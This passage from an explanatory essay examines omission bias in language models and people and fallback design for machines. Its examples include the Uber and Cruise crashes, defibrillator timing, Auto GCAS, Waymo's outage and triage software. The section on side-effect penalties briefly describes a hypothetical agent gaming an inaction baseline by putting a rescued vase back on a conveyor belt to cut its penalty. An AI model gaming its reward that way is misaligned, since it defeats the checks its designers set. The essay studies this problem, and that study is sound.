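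Lee and colleagues tested 13 models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a deer hit by a car is suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer painlessly if you ask, and the question is whether you would ask. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you would stop them. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no". Answering "no" both times means accepting whatever would happen by default. A model that did this in medicine might advise letting a scheduled operation go ahead, but advise against arranging the same operation if nobody had scheduled it.

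| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. The small Llama 3.1 model answered "no" to both versions of a dilemma 49.1% of the time, and the large one 11.0%. But a low rate doesn't always mean good judgement, since Gemini 2.0 Flash often chose to intervene in both versions. Lee and colleagues also raised the percentages by selecting scenarios on which ethical theories disagree. In a random sample, the rates were about half as high on average.

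Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing the bias in eight of the models. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the share of "no" to both from 30.0% to 14.0% on average, but raised "yes" to both from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it worsened the bias and raised "no" to both to 40.4%. Lee and colleagues think that a model that first answers in favour of inaction goes on to rationalise that answer.

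In this test, "no" always means inaction, so a model that tends to say "no" looks as if it has omission bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that this is a real problem. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and varied the question, the order of the options and the answer labels. The form of the answer affected every model in some way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a strong bias towards the word "no", which may explain part of its score in the table. GPT-5.6-Luna tended to give the affirmative answer even when the options were labelled A and B.

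When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of the answers were clear, and the answers closely matched the models' ratings of each option. Asking for decisions this way would be a better test for omission bias. Huang's main results concern the form of the answer, so it is still unclear how strongly the newest models favour inaction itself.

Teams of agents may behave differently from single models. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), group discussion made two models considerably more willing to endorse harmful actions for the greater good and a third less willing.

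### Whether people blame robots for inaction

Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, told people about four miners in a runaway train heading for a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save the four but kill a miner working there. In the first of three experiments, 633 participants read that a repairman, a robot or an AI system had or hadn't switched the train, and rated how much blame that agent deserved. People blamed a human more for switching the train but a robot more for not switching it.

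This reversal appeared only when a picture showed the robot as a machine, not when it looked human. The same laboratory had earlier found that the reversal can also disappear when the story emphasises the victims' plight. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found parallel judgements in the United States and Japan.

One explanation is that people want robots to save as many lives as possible, but later experiments complicate that explanation. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall and colleagues gave 3,752 people rescue dilemmas in which doing nothing wasn't an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent person than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.

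People do not always hold machines to a different standard. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame?*, found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether the agent was a human or a machine. But Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found that both people and language models blame driverless cars more than human drivers.

These experiments measure what people expect of machines, which isn't evidence of what machines ought to do. They do suggest that a rescue service can't rely on inaction to protect it from blame.

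### When restraint is still right

An agent with a duty to help can't excuse a preventable death just by saying it did nothing. It may still have good reasons to hold back, such as doubt about who would benefit, the chance to decide later, or a patient's refusal.

A doctor who takes Leo's ventilator away knows that Leo will die, but can only estimate how much Ruth will gain. If the estimates are sound, moving the ventilator still saves more people on average. But the SOFA score was barely better than a coin toss at ranking COVID-19 patients on life support by their chance of survival. If a hospital moved ventilators because of small differences in such a score, it would often take one from a patient whose prospects were just as good as the recipient's, and waste the treatment that patient had already had. A hospital could therefore require a large difference in prospects before it moves a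 ventilator.

When better information is on the way, reversibility is a reason to wait. If Leo keeps the ventilator for another hour, the hospital can still move it later, but if the hospital switches it off and he dies, it can't bring him back. This argument works only while nobody else urgently needs the ventilator. Once Ruth is waiting, she may die because of the delay, and that can't be undone either.

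Consent can settle whether doing nothing is justified when only one patient is involved. If a competent patient refuses an operation, the surgeon has an excellent reason not to operate, even if the patient dies. Consent helps less when two patients need the same ventilator, because the one using it may refuse to give it up and the other hasn't agreed to go without.

Patrick Ennis could explain to the inquiry why he left casualties in the City Room untreated. When triage software leaves a message at the bottom of an inbox because the message scored just below a threshold, the people who chose that threshold should also be able to explain why it was left there.

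## What a machine should do when stopping is dangerous

A driverless car that stops on a level crossing leaves its passengers on the track. Triage software that stops working leaves patients to wait in order of arrival, regardless of how sick they are. Engineers still choose stopping as the fallback for most machines, and for many it is a good choice. It works badly when the state that results from stopping is itself harmful, or when the machine has misread its situation.

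### Safe states and machines that lack them

A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine can stay without hurting anyone. For a train, this usually means standing still while signals hold back the trains behind. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if a fault puts it into a safe state. Train brakes are fail-safe because air pressure in a pipe along the train holds them off, so a leak or a broken coupling applies them. Stopping is not always safe, however, since a train that stops in a burning tunnel keeps its passengers in the smoke.

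An aircraft in flight has no safe state, because it can't stop in mid-air. Its designers aim to make it *fail-operational*, able to keep doing its essential work after a fault, though perhaps less well. For example, an airliner with two engines can reach an airport on one. This approach costs more, because the aircraft has to carry backup parts, and it fails if one cause disables both a part and its backup.

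A driverless car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway is in far more danger than one that stops on the hard shoulder. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The word "minimal" implies that some risk remains, and the amount depends on where the car stops.

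Getting to a good stopping place requires a car that still works. An engineering analysis that Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, filed with a Californian regulator lists five "degraded states":

1. With a harmless fault, the car carries on until the end of its shift.
2. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot.
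3. With a fault that threatens its ability to drive, it pulls over at the roadside.
4. If it loses part of its main driving system, a backup system slows it gradually and steers it away from places such as junctions.
5. If it loses the whole main system, it stops quickly in its lane.

The design is fail-operational at the top of the list and close to fail-safe at the bottom. The more functions the car has lost, the fewer places it can stop. The design also depends on the car detecting what is wrong with it, and in both car crashes described below, the software misidentified what was in front of the car or under it.

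### Tempe, 2018: waiting to avoid a false alarm

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed what the software did.

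| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer round, and suppressed braking |
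| 0.2 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

The second without braking was deliberate. When a situation called for harder braking than the software's normal limit, it delayed braking for one second to verify the hazard and look for another path, or to let the operator take over. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable, since a car behind may run into one that brakes suddenly. Cruise later had the opposite problem and recalled software in 1,194 vehicles because it could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist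 came up behind, according to the recall record *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

During the second that Uber's system waited, the car kept travelling at about 43 miles an hour, covering 19 metres. The operator was the fallback, but the system did not alert her when the suppression began. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors.

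After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, removing this rule's one-second wait alone would have achieved little. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. On that road it could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to engage, full braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 20, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles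 an hour.

Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limit allows even when that can only soften a crash, and to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes. Uber also stopped switching off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking while the software was driving.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 miles an hour. Exponent, the engineering firm whose analysis Cruise filed, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

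The robotaxi then stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour and came to rest nearly nine seconds after the impact.

Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision partly by where the impact was. The car stayed put after some collisions and pulled out of traffic after many others. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side collision. After a side collision, the software was programmed to stop the car in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software looked for a better place to stop.

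An unrelated safeguard ended the dragging. The left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and after 5.8 seconds the software treated this as a fault and triggered an immediate stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it never identified or tracked a person under the car. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

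Most of this detail comes from a firm working on Cruise's case. NHTSA, the federal regulator, closed its case in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), is short and relies largely on Cruise's account of the defect. The two sources agree on the main point, that the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and states that the corrected software would have kept the car stationary.

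After most collisions, pulling over is sensible because a stationary car blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it. But if someone is underneath, pulling over causes injuries the car can't undo, while a car that stays put unnecessarily can still pull over a minute later. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the formula for the decision threshold given earlier implies that the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. The chance is far higher than that when a car has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. The software acted on its best guess about where the impact was, but even a small doubt about that guess should have kept the car still.

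### Defibrillators that wait longer

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, placed in the chest, monitors the heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms. It starts with either a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock, depending on the rhythm and the device's settings. A missed arrhythmia can kill the patient within minutes, so for a long time doctors set the devices to act almost at once.

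Acting at once also does harm. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes how shocks can weaken the heart muscle, set off new arrhythmias and lead to blood clots. In an earlier trial, over 80% of inappropriate shocks were responses to atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms that start above the heart's lower chambers. These rhythms are usually less dangerous than those that start in the lower chambers.

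The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether the devices should wait before giving treatment. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had the device as a precaution to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The table shows the delay before treatment at each heart rate, in beats per minute, and the results from the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012). The last column compares the death rate with that under the conventional setting.

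| Setting | 170–199 beats | 200–249 beats | 250 or more | Inappropriate treatment | Appropriate treatment | Relative death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s | 21% | 27% | 1 |
| High-rate | None | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 4% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Delayed | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s | 6% | 8% | 0.56 |

Patients with the delayed setting received appropriate treatment, meaning treatment of the kind of arrhythmia the device is there to stop, less than a third as often as patients with the conventional one. If the missing treatments had been necessary, more of these patients should have fainted or died. But BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) reports no difference in fainting and a lower death rate. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) infers that many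 of the slower arrhythmias end by themselves. An arrhythmia that is still present after a minute is much more likely to need treatment than one that has just begun, so waiting helps identify which ones to treat.

The fall in deaths is less certain than the fall in treatments because only 71 patients died in the trial. In the high-rate group, the true relative death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.85. In the delayed group, the range is 0.30 to 1.02, so chance could explain the difference. The College called the results hypothesis-generating.

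It is also unclear how needless treatment would cause so many deaths. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* found that patients who received inappropriate treatment died at 2.6 times the rate of others, and those who received appropriate shocks at 6.3 times. Appropriate shocks mostly go to patients with sicker hearts, so these comparisons have the same bias as the studies of delay in sepsis. The comparison between the three settings avoids this bias because the researchers assigned the settings at random.

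*Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* cites other evidence that supports longer waits. In an earlier study, PREPARE, less aggressive settings cut the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9% without increasing fainting from arrhythmias. The paper also explains why one delay doesn't suit every rhythm. In ventricular fibrillation the blood stops circulating, whereas the slower ventricular tachycardias vary widely and some patients tolerate them. The delayed setting therefore waits a minute at the slowest rates but only 2.5 seconds at the fastest.

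### The aircraft system that acts at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a tight turn. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a review of American military accidents in 2005–06, which found that such crashes were as common as before despite many warning systems.

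The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control instead. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares the path with a digital map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard at five times the force of gravity. Then it returns control to the pilot. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives its requirements in order of priority:

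1. *Do no harm*: the system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere*: pilots must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation without interruption.
3. *Prevent collisions*.

In practice, the first two requirements work as vetoes on when and how the safety system may act. Putting the system's purpose last seems odd because, taken literally, the order would favour a system that never acts, which would meet the first two requirements perfectly. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft, gives the example of a system that can't verify its orientation sensors and switches itself off, because otherwise it might pull the aircraft into the ground.

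Doing nothing is a good fallback here because a pilot is flying. On almost every flight the pilot is conscious and knows where the ground is, so an unnecessary recovery interrupts someone who is flying well. Pilots can also turn the system off, and they would soon do so if it interrupted them often, which would leave them unprotected. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more recklessly.

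To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. Engineers found that a recovery isn't a nuisance if it starts at most about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground. They used this margin to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path. A gentler manoeuvre would have to start earlier, when a competent pilot might still be planning to pull up.

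A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor repeatedly radioed "recover", with no effect. The automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft up with less than four seconds to spare. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

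### When waiting helps

| | Default state | Fallback action | Cost of a false action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, Tempe | The car drives on at about 43 mph | Hold off braking for a second and rely on the operator | Needless hard braking, perhaps a crash from behind | Pedestrian killed |
| Cruise, San Francisco | The car stands still, with a person underneath | Pull over | Dragging that person | Pedestrian dragged about 20 feet |
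| Defibrillator, MADIT-RIT | Many slower arrhythmias end, but the fastest kill | Wait, then treat if the rhythm continues | Pain, damage to the heart, a new arrhythmia | Fewer needless treatments and probably fewer deaths |
| Auto GCAS | The pilot flies on, or an unconscious pilot hits the ground | Leave control with the pilot until the last moment | A spoiled mission, danger in formation, pilots turning it off | 12 pilots saved |

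Uber's software, the defibrillators and Auto GCAS all delay action to avoid false alarms, but only Uber's delay ended in disaster. Uber's software waited one second however little time was left, and in Tempe only 1.2 seconds remained. Auto GCAS calculates the last moment at which a recovery still works and acts before it. The defibrillators' delayed setting shortens the wait as the rhythm becomes more dangerous, though they don't calculate a deadline.

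The delay also has to produce information. Waiting a minute shows whether an arrhythmia will stop, and waiting until the last seconds of a dive shows whether the pilot will pull up. Uber's one-second delay could have shown whether the operator would take over, but she got no signal to do so.

### Why "do nothing" is a bad baseline for an AI agent

Researchers in AI safety have met the same problem in theory. An agent with a narrow goal may cause damage that its goal doesn't mention, as when a robot told to carry a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. Listing every kind of damage in advance is impossible, so several researchers have proposed a general penalty for side effects:

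score = reward for the task − λ × (difference between the actual state and a baseline state)

The number λ sets how much side effects matter. The harder choice is the baseline, the state of the world against which to measure the agent's effects.

The simplest baseline, the world as it was at the start, penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. A robot in a restaurant could then improve its score by stopping customers from eating their food.

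*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests comparing the future under the agent's plan with the future in which the agent stays passive, so as to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. The paper also notes a weakness in this idea, which is that an agent carrying a heavy box is not being passive if it suddenly stops.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) identifies another problem with using inaction as a baseline. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing from the start, so after collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The paper proposes a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment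 on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) also uses a stepwise comparison.

A moving car is a harder case for the stepwise baseline, which is what would happen if the machine did nothing from now on. If the car is already going round a bend at speed, doing nothing means that nobody steers. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a crash does 90 units of damage, scraping a parked car does 5, and driving cleanly does none. Some methods penalise only outcomes worse than the baseline, while others penalise any difference from it.

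| Outcome | Baseline: nobody steers (90), penalise worse only | Baseline: nobody steers (90), penalise any difference | Baseline: controlled stop (1), penalise worse only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean driving | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Scraping a parked car | 0 | 85 | 4 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 89 |

If the baseline is what happens when nobody steers, a method that penalises only worse outcomes scores clean driving and a crash the same. A method that penalises any difference from the baseline penalises clean driving most, because clean driving prevents the crash. Using a controlled stop as the baseline ranks the three outcomes correctly.

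Amodei and colleagues had already proposed this kind of answer, which is to replace the null action with a policy known to be safe, even if it is not the best available, and improve on it from there. The fast reflex program in Muppidi and colleagues' real-time games is a small working example, since it keeps playing while the planner works. In their two board games the reflex program does nothing, which is harmless to the position because the board stays the same until a move is made.

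Measuring a machine's side effects against a safe baseline policy still requires somebody to know which policy is safe. Cruise's engineers thought of pulling over as the cautious response. If they had used it as the baseline, dragging the pedestrian would not have counted as a side effect.

### A procedure for choosing a fallback

The four cases and the theory suggest a procedure that designers could mostly carry out in advance, because a machine in an emergency rarely has time to come up with options.

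**Designers should list the available fallbacks.** The list should include "stop", "call a person" and "carry on", among others. Designers need to check what each one depends on. Uber's fallback depended on an attentive operator, and pulling over depends on working sensors and a correct map.

**The machine should estimate how the risk of each fallback changes over time.** Suppose a car loses its front cameras on a motorway. If it stops in its lane, it faces a made-up 0.3% risk each minute of being hit by another vehicle. If it creeps to the hard shoulder using its remaining sensors, it faces a 1% risk of crashing during the one-minute journey, but only 0.02% a minute after that.

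| Time until help arrives | Stop in the lane | Creep to the hard shoulder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 minutes | 6.0% | 1.4% |

Stopping in the lane is safer only if help comes within about three and a half minutes, but a designer who considered only the first minute would always choose it.

**A machine should prefer actions that are reversible or partial.** Uber's car could have braked moderately during the second when the hazard was still unconfirmed. Braking at 3 metres per second squared for one second takes off about 7 miles an hour, and the car can speed up again if the alarm is false. Staying put after a collision is also reversible. Such actions allow more time to gather information, which is most valuable when it is unclear what has happened.

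After a machine starts a fallback action, it should recheck its judgement of the situation, because the action's effects may show that the judgement was wrong. Cruise's car met resistance when it moved off, and its traction control responded 3.8 seconds after the impact, two seconds before the fault that finally stopped the car. A rule requiring the car to halt on unexplained resistance after a collision would have shortened the dragging. Where possible, the recheck should use different sensors from the original judgement, or it may repeat the same mistake.

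The procedure also applies to triage software. If the software can't tell how urgent a patient's vague symptoms are, it could provisionally rank the patient as urgent, alert a nurse and reassess the patient after ten minutes. This response is partial and reversible, like the tag that START suggests for casualties whom a responder might wrongly presume dead. But it makes other patients wait longer, so it works only while few patients need it.

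### Where the procedure fails

Partial actions can be worse than full ones. Auto GCAS pulls up hard because an aircraft that pulled up gently at the last moment would still hit the ground. Partial action helps when more effort steadily reduces the harm, as braking makes a crash less severe, but not when any effort below some minimum fails.

An action can also be reversible for the machine but not for people. A car that stops in a narrow street can drive off again later, but the delay may permanently harm a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it. When designers estimate the effects of a fallback over time, they have to include people outside the vehicle, whom the car may be unable to detect.

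A fallback that is harmless for one machine can be harmful when a whole fleet uses it at once. One car waiting for advice at a dark traffic light is a nuisance, but hundreds doing so can block traffic across a city, a danger shown by Waymo's 2025 outage.

The estimates may be poor because the situations that matter most are rare. Cruise had recorded 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians, only five of them collisions, and those records didn't prepare its software for a person thrown under the car from the next lane. MADIT-RIT could compare settings in 1,500 patients because arrhythmias are common in people with these devices. Engineers can't run such a trial on crashes, so they rely on simulations, which include only the accidents that somebody thought to put in them.

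## Human approval when there is little time

A person may notice something the machine missed, so calling one often looks like the safest fallback, but the default state continues until the person answers. The wait depends largely on how many other machines are requesting help at that moment, so engineers can't find out how long it will be by testing one machine at a time.

### How a queue for approval grows

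Suppose a team answers requests from a fleet of machines and can clear 60 an hour. If requests arrive at random and staff take them in order, the average time from sending a request to getting an answer is:

average time in hours = 1 ÷ (requests the team can clear per hour − requests arriving per hour)

| Requests per hour | Share of the team's time in use | Average time to an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
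| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 50 requests an hour, the team is idle for ten minutes of every hour, yet a machine waits an average of six minutes for a decision that takes one minute. This happens because requests sometimes bunch together, and a team with little spare time is slow to catch up. A 16% increase, to 58 requests an hour, makes the average wait five times as long.

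The formula treats the team as a single desk and gives long-run averages, so a short surge causes a backlog rather than an endless wait. If 90 requests arrive in one hour, about 30 are still unanswered when it ends, and the next request waits half an hour. If requests then fall to 50 an hour, the team needs about three more hours to clear the backlog.

Staff can reduce delays for urgent requests by answering them first. If a team receives 58 requests an hour and one in ten is urgent, staff would answer the urgent ones in about 2 minutes on average and the others in about 33. Without this priority, the average would be 30 minutes for all requests.

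Human approval is worth waiting for only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a human check raises a patient's chance of survival by 0.6 percentage points on average because it catches some mistakes, and that each minute of delay lowers that chance by 0.2 points. The check then helps only if it takes less than three minutes. If reviewers can answer that fast only when they receive fewer than 40 requests an hour, an approval rule that saves lives on quiet days would cause more deaths than it prevents on busy ones.

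It is better to decide in advance which actions agents can take without human approval than to let them act alone whenever the queue for approval is too long. Queues are longest when something unusual has happened, which is probably also when agents are most likely to make mistakes.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

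Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to the depot.

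The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most crossings went well. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

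At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA's account of a public hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. Waymo's staff or first responders had to remove cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff also struggled to reach the company, and in one case a response took almost an hour. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests that left cars standing in the road had also slowed its hotline for first responders.

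The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently. In San Francisco, one power failure caused many requests at once. Waiting cars also added to the congestion, which could hold up other cars and lead to more requests. A company that staffs its desk for an ordinary day plus a margin can't keep up with a surge like this.

Waymo has since made several changes:

- A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an alert, so that staff can respond sooner.
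- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests.
- Hotline dispatchers get more training.
- A "triage-type" system ranks operational problems by priority.

Marking the region is probably the most useful change because it prevents requests, while ranking requests only determines which ones wait. But Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, or how long its disabled cars blocked traffic, so outsiders can't tell how large a surge the company could handle now. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that a company that mishandled a blackout could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage the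 roads and the phone network as well as the power supply.

### Fleets that stopped in 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported for *Fortune*. The local police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026), so a backlog of approval requests probably did not cause the stoppage, and extra staff to answer requests probably would not have prevented it. But somebody would still have had to reach the passengers, and more than 100 cars needed help at once.

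Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it announced another pause before the next storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Stopping a whole fleet early leaves people without rides, but the cars can still reach a safe place to park, so nobody has to rescue them one by one.

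### Three ways to share triage with a machine

Shorter queues are of little use if the human check doesn't improve decisions. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of dividing triage between a person and software. In February 2021, they had 21 people without medical training play a hospital doctor in a simulated pandemic. The participants had three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited places for treatment at home. Each round brought 16 patients, who could get worse or die while waiting for a decision.

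Everyone first did a round alone and then, in random order, three rounds with software:

- *Advice*: the software showed statistics and recommended a place for each patient, and the participant decided.
- *Divided patients*: the participant gave some patients to the software. It passed patients back if their scores were too close to call, and warned the participant when it couldn't give a patient the level of care it had chosen.
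- *Autonomous triage*: the software followed guidelines and the values that the participant had stated beforehand, and decided about every patient. The participant could watch but not change the decisions.

The researchers measured how many simulated patients survived, how often decisions followed the ethical guidelines, and how much control and moral strain participants felt. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience had judged in advance which decisions would follow the guidelines.

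| | Alone | Advice | Divided patients | Autonomous triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the guidelines | Least often | More often than alone | Most often | No clear difference from alone |
| Patients who survived | Fewer | More than alone | More than alone | No clear difference from alone |
| Moral strain | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lowest |
| Feeling of control | No clear difference between the four | | | |

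Participants felt about as much in control when they couldn't change anything as when they made every decision, so asking supervisors whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether they are. The drop in moral strain is worrying if the person is still responsible for the result. An earlier study with medical experts, which Van den Bosch and colleagues cite, found that people tend to distance themselves from an agent's decisions even when told to stay critical.

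The experiment doesn't show that autonomous triage is bad in general, because the software used a simple score and didn't plan ahead. It gave each patient one to three points for symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and social factors. Intensive care required three points, so a patient with severe symptoms but slightly low priority on the other factors went to the ward even if an intensive-care bed was free. Participants sometimes kept a bed free for someone sicker who might come later, which broke the guidelines for one patient but could help the group.

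Participants all worked alone in the first round, so practice may explain part of the improvement in the rounds with advice and with divided patients. Practice can't explain why those two designs did better than autonomous triage, because the three designs came in random order. The sample was small, and one expert judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free. The attempt to measure whether decisions matched participants' own values failed, since decisions showed no relation to those values in any round.

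The researchers didn't report how long each decision took, and participants said they felt little time pressure. At a busier hospital, the advice design would leave patients waiting for approval, because a person has to decide about every one of them. Dividing the patients between the AI and people scales better, since a person decides about only some of them.

Hurried approval can also become a formality. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people followed an AI's suggestions less blindly when they had enough time to decide after seeing them. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises four conditions for effective oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A nurse who has to approve 200 rankings an hour has 18 seconds for each, so her approval could be of little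 use even if her hospital met the other three conditions.

### Standing orders

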